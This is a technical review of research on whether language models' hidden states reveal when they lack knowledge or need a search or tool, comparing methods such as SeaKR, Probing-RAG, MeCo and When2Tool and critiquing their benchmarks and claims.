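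Ferrando and colleagues collected basketball players, films, cities and songs from Wikidata, a public database, and asked Gemma 2, a family of open-weight models from Google, for facts about them. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts right, and as unknown if it got all of them wrong, and dropped the rest. For each feature they computed how often it was active on the last token of a name, and took the difference:

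s = (share of unknown names on which it is active) − (share of known names on which it is active)

A feature that is active on 80% of unknown names and 5% of known ones scores 0.75. To find general features, the researchers ranked them by their lowest score across the four types of name. The highest-ranked features were in the middle layers. One was active on the unknown names "Michael Joordan", "20 Angry Men" and "Turquoise Submarine", and its counterpart was active on the known names Michael Jordan, *12 Angry Men* and "Yellow Submarine".

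They then changed the hidden states. The steering formula is

h_new = h + α d_j

with α chosen so that the added vector was about twice as long as the hidden state itself. When they added the unknown-name direction while Gemma 2 2B read questions about unknown names, the model declined to answer almost all of them. The same direction made it decline a question about a well-known basketball player. Adding the known-name direction made refusals only slightly less common, though in one case it led the model to invent facts about a player who doesn't exist. Removing the unknown-name direction from all the weights that write to the residual stream reduced refusals much more. The effects were weaker in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B.

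The autoencoders were trained only on the base model, before its training as an assistant, yet the directions affected refusals in the chat version. Ferrando and colleagues take this as a sign that the later training reused a distinction the model already made. In these models, early attention heads gather the parts of a name at its last token, and later heads copy facts about the name from there to the end of the prompt. They also found that the unknown-name direction reduces the later heads' attention to the name, so those heads copy fewer facts.

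Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, found a related circuit in Anthropic's commercial model Claude 3.5 Haiku. They traced how features influence each other in a more interpretable approximation of the model, then tested the result by changing features in the model itself. In their account, the model refuses by default because the chat format alone activates a group of "can't answer" features. An unfamiliar name strengthens these features. A familiar name activates "known entity" and "known answer" features, which suppress the "can't answer" features and allow the model to answer.

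When asked which sport Michael Batkin plays, the model said it could find no record of him. When the researchers strengthened the known-answer features, it named an apparently random sport, sometimes chess. When they weakened these features on a question about Michael Jordan, the model sometimes answered with words such as "Hypothetical" instead of "Basketball".

The circuit also accounts for one confident error. Asked to name a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, the model named a famous paper he didn't write. Several known-entity features were active, though more weakly than for Michael Jordan, and when the researchers strongly suppressed them, the model declined to answer. Recognising Karpathy's name was apparently enough to block the refusal, although the model couldn't recall a paper of his. A search trigger that relied on the same features would fail on questions like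 this one about obscure facts about famous people.

The details are uncertain. Activating the unfamiliar-name features didn't make the model refuse the question about Michael Jordan, and the interventions that worked had to be much larger than the features' natural activity. Lindsey and colleagues conclude that they found only part of the mechanism, and report that their tracing method gives satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they try. Neither group gave its model a search tool, so the experiments concern refusals, and a model might use a different mechanism to decide whether to search.

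### SeaKR: disagreement between hidden states

Two retrieval systems from 2024 use hidden states to decide when to search. SeaKR, by Yao and colleagues, needs no training. It samples several versions of the model's next reasoning step and measures how much their hidden states differ, on the assumption that a model that lacks the relevant fact will write something different each time.

The harness takes the hidden state at the marker that ends each sampled version, because attention lets that token draw on everything before it. With k versions it builds a k × k table of dot products, the Gram matrix, and computes its determinant:

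G_ij = h_i · h_j,  U = det(G + εI)

The small constant ε keeps the determinant above zero. For two vectors of length 1 at an angle θ, and leaving ε aside, the determinant is 1 − cos²θ. If the vectors are nearly parallel, with a cosine of 0.99, it is about 0.02. If the cosine is 0.5, it is 0.75. In general, the determinant is the squared volume of the box that the vectors span, so it shrinks when they point the same way. (The scores that Yao and colleagues print are negative, so they are presumably logarithms of this quantity.)

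One round of SeaKR goes as follows:

1. The model samples 20 versions of its next reasoning step, and the harness computes U from their hidden states in the middle layer.
2. If U is at most −6, the model writes the step unaided. If U is higher, the harness drafts the step, deletes the improbable tokens and searches for what remains, as FLARE does.
3. The harness adds each of the top three passages to the prompt in turn, computes U again, and keeps the passage that gives the lowest value.
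4. The model writes the step with that passage in its prompt and goes on to the next one.

On questions that need several searches, the model generates two final answers, one from its own reasoning steps and one from the collected passages, and the harness keeps the one with the lower U.

In one of the paper's examples, the question is whether the director Alejandro Jodorowsky lived longer than Philip Saville. The model drafted a birth date of 7 July 1929 for Jodorowsky with a U of −4.4, which was above the threshold for searching, so the harness searched. The first result was an interview that didn't help, and U was −4.37 with it in the prompt. The second result contained the correct date, 17 February 1929, and lowered U to −4.91, so SeaKR kept it. The margin between the two results was narrow, and U was still above the search threshold even with the correct date in the prompt.

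With Llama 2 7B Chat, SeaKR scored 36.0% F1 on 2WikiMultihopQA, against 30.0% for DRAGIN, the best of the other methods. On HotpotQA, SeaKR scored 39.7% and DRAGIN 34.2%. SeaKR and DRAGIN were within a point of each other on the simpler questions of TriviaQA, and FLARE did slightly better than SeaKR on Natural Questions.

The timing of the searches accounts for less than half of this lead. Yao and colleagues tested the system with parts removed or replaced, using samples of 500 questions. The table gives the number of correct answers, calculated from their exact-match percentages.

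| Version of SeaKR | 2WikiMultihopQA | HotpotQA | Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 157 | 137 | 128 |
| Searches at every step | 145 | 134 | 127 |
| Keeps the search engine's top passage | 146 | 131 | 124 |
| Uses token entropy in place of hidden states | 150 | 131 | 124 |

Yao and colleagues conclude that it is necessary to decide when to search, because retrieved text can mislead the model. Their results support this on 2WikiMultihopQA, but on Natural Questions the trigger gained only one answer in 500. The entropy in the last row is a length-adjusted score from token probabilities, and using it lost between four and seven answers. A gap that small could be due to chance, although entropy did worse on all three datasets.

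The method's drawback is the computation needed to generate 20 samples. Yao and colleagues report that generating them in parallel takes roughly as long as generating one, but this doesn't reduce the total computation. If each of the three passages also gets 20 samples, one step with a search takes about 80 generations.

### Probing-RAG: a classifier on the draft answer

*Probing-RAG* (Baek, Chang and colleagues, 2024) avoids repeated sampling by using trained classifiers instead. The model first writes a short line of reasoning and an answer without any documents. The harness averages the hidden states over all the tokens of that draft and passes the average to a small neural network with one hidden layer. Gemma 2B, the main test model, has 18 layers, and every second layer from the sixth upwards has its own network. The harness adds up the networks' outputs for "search" and for "don't search".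 If the "search" total is higher by more than a set threshold, the harness searches with the question and the draft as the query. The model then writes a new draft from the documents, and the harness runs the classifiers on that draft too.

The training data consisted of 26,060 draft answers, half correct and half incorrect, to questions from HotpotQA, Natural Questions and TriviaQA. Some drafts came from the question alone and others from a prompt that also contained retrieved passages. Every wrong draft received the label "search", even if the prompt already contained passages and another search would not have helped. The classifiers thus learned to predict whether a draft was wrong, not whether a search would correct it.

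With Gemma 2B, Probing-RAG averaged 35.8% accuracy over five datasets of 500 questions each. The same model scored 29.2% without searching and 27.4% with one search per question. DRAGIN and FLARE scored 25.1% and 21.3%, worse than not searching. Probing-RAG's advantage was smaller with Mistral 7B, where it scored 34.7%, compared with 32.4% for one search per question.

Probing-RAG made 1,988 searches over the 2,500 questions, compared with 5,317 for FLARE and 13,570 for DRAGIN, and it answered 57% of the questions without searching. The model writes a new draft after each search, so it averages about 1.8 drafts per question. The classifiers take up 5 megabytes. Training them on 1,000 examples instead of 26,060 lowered average accuracy by just over one percentage point.

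Probing-RAG's gain is larger than better decisions about when to search can explain. Baek and colleagues found that, of the HotpotQA questions Gemma 2B answered correctly on its own, it still answered 73.8% correctly after one search. If that rate also holds in the main test, where the model scored 28.0% alone and 28.2% with a search, it answered about 20.7% of the questions correctly both ways and another 7.5% only with the search. A perfect rule for choosing between the two would score about 35.5%, and Probing-RAG scored 39.4%. The same calculation gives a similar result on three of the other four datasets. The remainder must come from something else, such as the second and third searches or the use of the draft in the query. A single classifier was right about 70% of the time, which is useful but well short of the perfect rule assumed here.

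Baek and colleagues didn't test their system with a plain entropy score in place of the classifiers, so it isn't clear how much the hidden states added beyond token probabilities.

### Comparison with simpler triggers

Moskvoretskii and colleagues compared methods on Llama 3.1 8B, including SeaKR but not Probing-RAG. The table gives each score's AUROC for separating questions the model could answer alone from the rest. This measures the retrieval trigger separately from the quality of the queries and documents.

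| Score | Natural Questions | SQuAD | TriviaQA | 2WikiMultihopQA | HotpotQA | MuSiQue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SeaKR (hidden states) | 0.64 | 0.77 | 0.78 | 0.37 | 0.55 | 0.56 |
| Mean token entropy | 0.62 | 0.74 | 0.72 | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.64 |
| FLARE | 0.59 | 0.58 | 0.57 | 0.62 | 0.54 | 0.51 |
| DRAGIN | 0.57 | 0.58 | 0.52 | 0.46 | 0.51 | 0.49 |

On the first three datasets, which ask about a single fact, SeaKR's score was the best in the table, though only slightly ahead of the average entropy of one draft answer. It fell far behind on the other three, which use chained questions. Its 0.37 on 2WikiMultihopQA is worse than guessing, which means the model was more often right when SeaKR's score indicated uncertainty. Moskvoretskii and colleagues suggest that hidden states may contain little information about whether a model can answer a complex question. That would fit the failure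 of the question-only probes on GSM8K.

A good ranking didn't lead to good decisions either. On TriviaQA, SeaKR had the highest AUROC of the four, but its decisions about which questions needed a search were right only 36% of the time. The model could answer 63.6% of the questions alone, so always searching would also score 36%. SeaKR averaged one search per question, the maximum its original design allowed for simple questions. The hidden states separated the questions fairly well, but the threshold, which Yao and colleagues had set on Llama 2 with questions from Natural Questions, apparently didn't suit the newer model. On Natural Questions, SeaKR's final accuracy was 40.6%, below the 44.6% the model reached without searching.

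The methods differ greatly in how many times they call the language model. SeaKR called it 14.6 times per simple question and 10 to 12 times per chained one. DRAGIN needed four to six calls. Rowen, which compares answers in English and Chinese and across different models, needed up to 80. A trigger based on mean entropy needs at most two calls, one for a draft and, if it fires, one for another answer. Moskvoretskii and colleagues report two calls or fewer for all their simple uncertainty scores, but some of these scores compare several sampled answers, and the count evidently leaves out the extra samples. Mean entropy therefore clearly saves calls, but the savings from the other scores are doubtful.

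As a group, uncertainty scores that use internal states ranked below the rest in both final accuracy and AUROC. They also led to fewer searches, which suggests overconfidence. The researchers measured how easily a classifier built on each score could fit random labels, and those built on internal scores did so most easily. Classifiers this flexible are more likely to fit accidents of the training data. When the researchers trained the classifiers on one dataset and used them on another, final accuracy usually fell by less than 4%, but the classifiers became clearly worse at deciding which questions needed a search, and the number of searches went up.

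On current evidence, a hidden-state trigger has a small advantage over entropy on simple factual questions and none on chained ones. However, the comparison covers only one model, with 8 billion parameters, and doesn't include a classifier like Probing-RAG's. Adaptive-RAG, one method that did well on chained questions, relies on a separate classifier that reads only the question and doesn't use the language model's internal state.

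### When searching makes the answer worse

Several of these experiments show that an unneeded search can replace a correct answer with a wrong one, as well as take time, so a harness should not ignore the knowledge boundary and search on every question. In the test by Baek and colleagues, a single search made Gemma 2B get 15% to 30% of the questions it had previously answered correctly wrong, depending on the dataset. With Probing-RAG, the loss was 3% to 9%.

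Whether searching improves overall accuracy depends on both the model and the questions. On TriviaQA, one search lowered Gemma 2B's accuracy from 45.4% to 38.8% but raised Mistral 7B's from 45.2% to 51.0%. Llama 3.1 8B could answer few questions from SQuAD or MuSiQue without searching, but Moskvoretskii and colleagues found that searching first helped only on SQuAD, where accuracy rose from 17.6% to 31.2%. On MuSiQue, accuracy was 10.6% without the search and 10.0% with it.

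*Adaptive Retrieval helps Reasoning in LLMs* (Shakya, Hartl and colleagues, 2026) studied search during mathematical reasoning. It compared Llama 3.1 8B under three conditions: reasoning without documents, receiving the results of one search before it began, and deciding for itself when to search. The searches covered a collection of mathematical texts or worked problems.

| | No search | Search before reasoning | Model decides |
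|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 82.1% | 75.8% | 83.2% |
| MATH-500 | 44.2% | 42.4% | 50.6% |

When the model could choose whether to search, it searched on 7.0% of the GSM8K problems and 38.8% of the harder MATH-500 problems. When it didn't search, it was right on 84.2% of the GSM8K problems and 63.7% of the MATH-500 problems. Shakya and colleagues take this as a sign that the model is confident and correct when it chooses not to search, and they stress that 63.7% is 19.5 points above the 44.2% it scored without a search tool. But the 44.2% covers all the MATH-500 problems, while the 63.7% covers only those the model chose to solve without searching, which were probably easier.

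On GSM8K, their counts allow a fairer comparison. The model searched on 92 problems, of which it had solved 73 (79%) without the tool. It had solved 82% of the remaining 1,227. So the decision to search hardly separated the problems it could solve from those it couldn't. The searches did more harm than good, correcting six wrong answers and spoiling 16 right ones. The overall gain of 1.1 points must therefore come from problems on which the model didn't search, perhaps because the new prompt led it to reason differently. Shakya and colleagues attribute the gain to reflection triggered by retrieval, which is hard to reconcile with these counts.

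The decision to search was more informative on MATH-500. The share of problems on which the model searched rose from 14.0% at the easiest of five levels to 60.4% at the hardest. The overall accuracy implies that the model solved about 30% of the problems on which it searched, less than half its rate on the others. Some searches helped. In one case, the model looked up whether x⁴ + 4 can be factored, found the identity it needed and corrected an error it had made without the tool. But at the hardest level, its accuracy was 21.6% with the tool and 23.9% without it.

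## Do hidden states show that a tool is needed?

Search supplies missing facts, but a model may also need a tool when the prompt contains all the information it needs. Sun and colleagues built their benchmark, When2Tool, around three reasons for needing a tool: a calculation may be too large to do without one, a fact may be missing from the model's parameters, or a procedure may have too many steps to trace reliably.

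| Reason | Easy task | Hard task |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the calculation | 20 + 20 | 39,006,255,142 × 342,002,902,703 − 702,386,298 |
| Missing fact | The year of the first Moon landing | The year of the Accord of Velmorath, an invented treaty |
| Length of the procedure | The output of print(2+3) | The number of steps from 27 to 1 if even numbers are halved and each odd n becomes 3n + 1 (the answer is 111) |

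These needs show up differently in a prompt. A large multiplication is easy to recognize from its digits, but the code for the 111-step task fits on one line, and the Accord of Velmorath could pass for a real, obscure treaty. A general probe for tool need therefore can't rely on one cue, such as how familiar a name is.

### MeCo: a direction for self-assessment

Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Tool Use in Large Language Models with Meta-Cognition Trigger*, tried to use a single hidden-state direction for every kind of tool. Their method, MeCo, prompts the model to say whether it needs an external tool for a query, answering "Yes" or "No" and then explaining briefly. The harness uses the hidden state at that first word to keep or overturn the answer.

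The recipe for the direction comes from representation engineering, a 2023 approach by Zou and colleagues, who used it to find directions for traits such as honesty. It has four steps:

1. A commercial language model writes queries, each with a Yes or No answer and a brief explanation.
2. The researchers put each query and answer under two instructions. One tells the model to imagine that it has "strong meta-cognition" and is constantly aware of its limitations. The other tells it that it has weak meta-cognition and is often unaware of them. The answer text is the same in both cases.
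3. They cut the answer off after each token in turn and store the hidden state of the last token under both instructions. An explanation of 40 tokens gives 40 pairs.
4. They subtract the members of each pair, flip the sign of every second difference, and run principal component analysis (PCA) on the result, separately for each layer.

The input to the PCA is

x_i = (−1)^i (h_i⁺ − h_i⁻)

where h⁺ and h⁻ are the hidden states under the strong and weak instructions. PCA finds the direction v along which a set of vectors varies most. It normally subtracts their average first, which would remove exactly what the differences have in common. With half of them flipped, the average is close to zero and the shared direction becomes the one with the most variation.

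On held-out examples, v separated the strong instruction from the weak one almost perfectly, and fewer than ten queries were enough to find it. But this test concerns the instruction the model received, not whether a query needs a tool. That second link depends on the score the harness gives to a new query,

score = h · v

where h is the hidden state at the word "Yes" or "No" in one layer near the end of the network. Li and colleagues found that averaging over layers worked badly because the scores had different ranges.

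They then used labelled queries to set two thresholds, l_yes and l_no. The harness changes a "Yes" to a "No" unless its score is above l_yes, and a "No" to a "Yes" unless its score is below l_no. If l_yes were 2 and l_no were −1, it would change a "Yes" that scored 1.4 and a "No" that scored 0.3.

Li and colleagues interpret a high score as accurate self-assessment, but the score seems to measure whether a query needs a tool. In their results, correct "Yes" replies scored higher than incorrect ones, while correct "No" replies scored lower than incorrect ones. They attribute this to the different embeddings of the two words. But the query needs a tool both when "Yes" is correct and when "No" is incorrect, so within each group of replies, the queries that needed a tool scored higher.

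The first test set was MetaTool, a 2023 benchmark of 1,040 queries. The table compares the accuracy of three decision methods: the model's own first word, a threshold on the probability of "Yes" relative to "No", and MeCo. The short prompt contains only the instruction and the query, while the long one adds reasons for using tools and five examples.

| Model and prompt | Own answer | Threshold on P(Yes) | MeCo |
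|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, long | 61.9% | 63.5% | 65.0% |
| Llama 3 8B, short | 58.3% | 62.7% | 74.0% |
| Llama 3 70B, long | 84.6% | 84.8% | 85.4% |
| Llama 3 70B, short | 68.8% | 73.7% | 79.6% |
| Mistral 7B, long | 69.0% | 71.2% | 75.4% |
| Mistral 7B, short | 68.5% | 73.1% | 74.7% |

MeCo scored highest in every comparison, but its lead over the probability threshold ranged from 0.6 to 11.3 points. After the researchers fine-tuned the models on 4,000 tool-use examples, the lead was between 1.0 and 4.1 points. Fine-tuning raised the accuracy of Llama 3 8B's own answers by more than 20 points.

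They also built a larger benchmark, MeCa, with 7,000 human-checked queries in six tasks. In some tasks, the model gets one tool or a list of tools, which may be irrelevant to the query, and in others, the query comes at the end of a conversation. Across the six tasks, two models and two prompts, MeCo was the most accurate method in 23 of 24 comparisons before fine-tuning and 17 of 24 after it. These results are good but less uniform than the "consistent" superiority the paper claims.

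The labels are a bigger problem than the margins. One of the examples in the long prompt, taken unchanged from MetaTool, is "How's the weather in London right now?" with the answer "No", even though the prompt lists real-time data as the first reason for using a tool.

The retrieval part of MeCa gives every model the same labels, so a model can lose points for not searching when it already knows the answer. It contains 150 questions about well-known facts and 150 about recent news, and every news question is labeled as needing a search. GPT-4 Turbo scored 84%, below GPT-3.5 Turbo's 86%, which Li and colleagues attribute to GPT-4 Turbo searching less often because its knowledge was more up to date. MeCo raised Llama 3 8B from 63% to 76% on these questions, but the probability threshold alone reached 75%.

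The MeCo experiments also scored only the decision about whether to use a tool. The model never carried out the task, so the results don't show whether it would have used the tool correctly or answered better with it.

### Chain-of-Tools: a test at every token

MeCo makes one decision per query, but a long answer may need a calculator in the middle. Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Tools*, placed a small classifier, the tool judge, on top of a frozen language model and ran it before every token of the answer. It computes

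J(h) = W_down (σ(W_gate h) ⊗ W_up h)

from the hidden state h of the latest token. The matrices W_gate and W_up each transform h, σ is a nonlinear function, ⊗ multiplies the two results number by number, and W_down reduces the product to one score between 0 and 1. Because of σ and the multiplication, this isn't a linear probe.

If the score is 0.5 or less, the model writes its next token as usual. If it is higher, a second module compares the hidden state of the question and partial answer with a vector for each available tool and picks the closest match. The model then fills in the tool's arguments, the harness runs the tool, and the result goes into the answer. For example, if the user asks about tomorrow's weather at their destination, the model might start a sentence and the weather tool might supply the word "sunny".

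To train the judge, the researchers marked each token position in worked answers with a 1 if a tool call belonged there and a 0 if it didn't. The judge therefore learns where a worked solution uses a tool, not where this model would go wrong. It also replaces the model's own decision, since a call begins whenever the judge's score crosses the threshold, whatever the model would have written next.

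With Llama 2 7B, the full system solved 19% of the problems in GSM8K-XL, a version of GSM8K with four arithmetic operations as tools. ToolkenGPT, an earlier method that adds a special vocabulary token for each tool, solved 18%. On FuncQA, which has 13 arithmetic tools, the full system solved 53% of the problems that need one operation and 7% of those that need several, compared with 48% and 6% for ToolkenGPT. FuncQA has only 60 problems of the first kind and 68 of the second, so the system solved about three more of the first and one more of the second. With Mistral 7B, it solved 42% of GSM8K-XL, compared with 14% for plain prompting.

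Wu, Zhu and colleagues don't report the judge's accuracy separately. A correct answer also depends on the choice of tool, the arguments and the model's reasoning, and the gain with Mistral might come largely from having a calculator. Their tests on knowledge questions measured only whether the system picked the right tool. Chain-of-Tools is a working design for testing at every token whether to call a tool, but it provides little evidence about how clearly the hidden state shows where a call should go.

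### What kind of help a request needs

*Structured but Silent* uses probes at the last prompt token to predict three properties of a request: whether it needs outside information, whether it needs a calculation or other processing, and whether it changes something in the world, such as a booking. These yes-or-no properties combine into eight classes. For example, a request to work out an 18% tip on an $85 dinner and enter the total in an expense report needs no outside information, but it does need a calculation and a change to the report.

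The probes learned from 1,600 requests. They got all three properties right for 92.5% to 94.8% of 920 test requests, depending on which of four open-weight models supplied the hidden states. Random guessing would get all three right 12.5% of the time. The same models did much worse when prompted with four examples to classify the requests in words. For Llama 3.1 8B, the best layer for detecting a need for outside information was the 14th of 32.

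The researchers also wrote 220 requests with misleading wording. In one, the user says that a report titled "Current Stock" lists 44 USB-C cables and asks how many cables the report lists. The title suggests a live inventory, but the answer is in the request. On these requests, the probes beat the best text-only classifier by about 20 to 24 percentage points.

This is good evidence that the hidden state contains more than keywords, but the labels again don't depend on which model is being tested. A request counts as needing no outside information if the model could answer from its parameters, yet all four models share one set of labels. Any arithmetic counts as processing, whether it involves a few books of stamps or numbers in the trillions. The probes identify the kind of request, but a harness would still have to determine whether the model can handle it without a tool.

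An agent working on a multi-step task must decide before each action whether it needs a tool. In *Beyond the Black Box*, Tatsat and Shater (2026), at Barclays, studied this decision using recorded multi-step tasks from an NVIDIA dataset. They rebuilt the text an agent would have before each step and ran it through GPT-OSS-20B and Gemma 3 27B. They averaged the hidden states over the last 32 tokens, used sparse autoencoders to turn the averages into features, and trained a linear probe on these features. They labeled a step "tool needed" if the next action in the reference solution was a tool call.

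A probe on the raw hidden states predicted these labels better than one on the features, but Tatsat and Shater kept the features because a person auditing a decision can inspect them. They set the most important features to zero only in the probe's input, and they point out that this tests their monitor, not the model's own choice. Their label also records what a reference solution did next, so a step counts as needing the tool if the reference solution used it there, even if the model could have done the step itself.

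### When2Tool: labels from each model's failures

Sun and colleagues avoided this problem by taking each label from the model's own unaided attempt. They tested four Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 32 billion parameters and two Llama models with 8 and 70 billion.

When2Tool has 18 environments, each a family of similar tasks with its own simulated tools. Each of the three reasons has six environments. In five of them the tasks mostly need a single call, and in the sixth they need a chain of three calls. The 15 single-call environments cover topics such as statistics, prime numbers, ciphers, dates and meeting schedules. Each has three levels of difficulty, with 20 training and 50 test tasks per level, for a total of 900 training and 2,250 test tasks.

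The labels differ widely between models. Without tools, Qwen3-1.7B solved only 37.0% of the easy tasks, while Qwen3-32B solved 69.1% of the medium ones.

Some of the example answers in the paper are wrong. The paper gives "CIPHER" as the decoding of "NWTPYE", shifted by 11 letters, but the correct answer is "CLIENT". It also gives the determinant of a 3 × 3 matrix as −17 when it is −36. These errors may be only in the write-up. If the data had such errors too, a model that answered correctly would be labelled as needing a tool. Qwen3-32B matched the reference answers on 94% of the tasks when it had tools, so errors can't be common unless the tools make the same ones.

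The main probe is a linear probe on the hidden states of all layers at the last prompt token. The researchers also trained probes on single layers and with smaller training sets, and a separate probe for the chained tasks. The table gives the AUROC on test tasks.

| Model | All layers | Middle layer | Last layer | All layers, 90 examples | Chained tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.86 | 0.81 | 0.84 |
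| Qwen3-4B | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.97 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.96 | 0.92 | 0.93 | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.89 | 0.94 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.93 | 0.89 | 0.88 | 0.82 | 0.90 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.83 | 0.80 |

These scores are well above those of most search triggers tested on question answering, though When2Tool also covers a wider range of difficulty, which makes ranking easier. For every model, the better of the two single layers scored within about 0.03 of the full probe, which joins the layers, so a simpler system could use one layer with little loss in score.

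The probe's accuracy was between 85% and 89%. Five of the models failed roughly half of the tasks without tools, so for them the probe did far better than always predicting the more common answer. Qwen3-1.7B failed 77% of all the tasks in the benchmark, so always predicting "needed" would have been right about three-quarters of the time, compared with 85% for the probe.

Ninety examples is only two for each combination of environment and difficulty level. The probe works with so few, which suggests that the signal is strong but also that tasks within an environment resemble each other. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that their controls don't rule out the possibility that the probe partly detects surface signs of difficulty.

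In the chained tasks, the result of each step feeds into the next. An easy task asks the model to compute x = 40 − 10, then y = x + 5, then z = y − 19. In the hard tasks, the numbers reach hundreds of billions, or all the facts are invented. The probe was trained on 180 tasks and tested on 450. Each label covered a whole chain, so the probe predicts whether the model will fail somewhere in the chain, but not at which step.

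Llama 3.3 70B had the lowest score on these tasks, 0.80. Sun and colleagues suggest that its labels were noisier because the model made too few calls by default. That explanation is hard to follow, since the labels come from runs without tools. The small training set is a more likely cause. On the single-call tasks, the probe for this model reached only 0.83 with 90 training examples, but 0.91 with 225.

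### How the same models use their tools

If a model decided when to call a tool as accurately as the probe predicts need, it would make few calls on easy tasks. But with a neutral prompt, the six models averaged between 0.94 and 1.95 calls per single-call task. Llama 3.3 70B made 1,482 calls on the 750 easy tasks, and Qwen3-1.7B made 864. These averages overstate the number of tasks with a call, because some tasks take two calls and a model can call repeatedly, but the models clearly overused tools.

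Sun and colleagues first tried to reduce tool use by changing the prompt. Telling the models to use tools only if necessary saved only 0.06 calls per task on average. Telling them not to use any tools had a large effect, though Qwen3-32B still made 451 calls.

An intermediate prompt described tools as expensive and asked the models to use them sparingly. The table shows how many correct answers the models lost for every 100 calls avoided, calculated from the changes in accuracy and number of calls on the study's project page.

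| Model | Easy tasks | Medium tasks | Hard tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 17 | 24 | 42 |
| Qwen3-14B | 15 | 24 | 58 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 3 gained | 5 gained | about 0.5 |

For the two Qwen models, the prompt clearly removed needed calls along with unneeded ones. On the hard tasks, Qwen3-14B made about half a call less per task, and its accuracy fell by 27 points. The paper states that the pattern holds across model sizes, but it doesn't hold for the Llama models. Llama 3.3 70B lost almost no accuracy, probably because it was making nearly two calls per task, many of them unneeded, and Llama 3.1 8B became 2 points more accurate overall.

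The researchers also tried having the model reason about whether it needed a tool before acting. With the neutral prompt, this nearly ended tool use in the Llama models. Llama 3.1 8B made about 2 valid calls in 2,250 tasks, and its accuracy fell from 79.5% to 31.2%. Llama 3.3 70B made none, and its accuracy fell from 83.1% to 47.9%. Both models wrote that they would call a tool and then failed to produce a valid call. The probe's AUROC for these two models was 0.93 and 0.94.

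Sun and colleagues call this their most striking evidence that a model can represent the need for a tool without being able to express it. I think it shows less than that. A model that writes that it will use a tool has expressed the need for one, but failed to format the call correctly. Comparing the reasoning with the probe would require scoring the conclusion stated in the reasoning for each task against the same labels. The probe also has an advantage because it learned from 900 records of the model's successes and failures, which the model never received.

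Reasoning worked better in the Qwen models. It reduced Qwen3-14B's calls from 2,211 to 1,589, while accuracy fell only from 93.7% to 92.0%. It halved Qwen3-4B's calls but lowered its accuracy by about 6 points. When the researchers combined reasoning with the instruction to use tools only if necessary, average accuracy over the six models fell by 15.8 points. Nearly all of that drop came from the two Llama models, and the four Qwen models lost about 3 points on average.

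## Do the probes read the model's own limits or the difficulty of the question?

Long numbers and unfamiliar names are signs that a question is hard for any reader. The model's hidden state at the end of the prompt will contain some trace of them, so a probe for tool need could score well by detecting that trace.

A probe trained on labels made from the model's own failures can still be reading the difficulty of the question. Suppose a model multiplies numbers of up to four digits correctly and always fails on longer ones. A rule that counts digits then predicts every label. The only fact specific to this model is the four-digit cut-off, which a probe can learn from the labels, so the hidden state only has to supply the digit count.

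Seo, Lee and Yeo (2025), in *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts*, put the objection formally. They split the information in a hidden state into s_Q, which any reader could get from the question (its topic or its format), and s_M, which concerns the model, such as whether it has stored the fact. A probe computes

p = φ(s_Q, s_M)

and a high score doesn't show which part it relies on. Seo and colleagues count only the use of s_M as self-awareness.

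The model's own limits and the difficulty of the question overlap. A person's fame seems like a property of the question, but it also affects how often the name appeared in the training text, and so whether the model learned the facts. The familiar-name features that Ferrando and colleagues found in Gemma 2 could reflect either one.

### Tests that could separate the two

| Test | Procedure | Result that would point to the model's own limits |
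|---|---|---|
| Text-only classifier | Predict the same labels from the question's text | Hidden states predict clearly better |
| Another model's labels | Pair one model's hidden states with a second model's failures | Prediction gets worse |
| Transfer | Apply the probe to a different kind of task without retraining | The score holds up where the old cues are missing |
| Matched surface form | Compare questions of the same length, format and topic | The probe still separates successes from failures |
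| Shuffled labels | Retrain the probe on randomly assigned labels | None, since this test only detects faults in the evaluation |

Shuffling the labels is a limited control. If a probe trained on shuffled labels still beats chance on new questions, the evaluation is flawed. But a probe that passes this test may still rely on the number of digits in the question, which correlates with the real labels but not the shuffled ones.

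In the study by Cheng and colleagues, the need labels of Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.2 3B differ on at least 1,507 of the 4,000 arithmetic problems. But the two models might find the same problems hard and start failing at different levels of difficulty. A single difficulty scale would then rank the problems correctly for both models, and a probe for either one could reach a perfect AUROC without any self-knowledge. The most informative problems are those that the weaker model solves and the stronger one doesn't, because a single scale can't explain them.

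### How far the question alone goes

Seo and colleagues tested how well a classifier with no access to Llama 3 8B could predict whether the model would answer a question correctly. They trained the classifier on the output of sBERT, a sentence encoder with 22.7 million parameters. An encoder that small can hold few facts, so they assume it captures little beyond the question's subject and form. The classifier's AUROC was between 0.67 and 0.83 on six datasets.

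They also looked for the shortcuts behind these scores. A model may be strong in science and weak in history, so the subject alone predicts success. A model that guesses on a question with two possible answers has a 50% chance of being right. Answer keys can also be incomplete. If the key lists only physics as Daniel Bernoulli's field, "mathematics" counts as an error, and a predictor can learn which kinds of question have incomplete keys.

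The researchers then removed some of the shortcuts. They dropped the two-choice questions from HotpotQA, split ParaRel and Explain so that the training and test questions came from different subject areas, and made both changes to Mintaka. The table gives the AUROC before and after these changes. The hidden-state predictor is a three-layer neural network.

| Dataset | Text only, before | Hidden state, before | Text only, after | Hidden state, after |
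|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mintaka | 0.67 | 0.77 | 0.62 | 0.73 |
| HotpotQA | 0.68 or 0.70 | 0.81 | 0.55 | 0.73 |
| ParaRel | 0.83 | 0.89 | 0.58 | 0.70 |
| Explain | 0.69 | 0.85 | 0.62 | 0.69 |

(The paper gives two values for the text-only score on HotpotQA.)

On ParaRel, a text-only predictor came within 6 points of the probe's 0.89. When the subject areas changed between training and testing, both predictors got much worse, but the probe's lead grew to 13 points. The lead also grew on HotpotQA.

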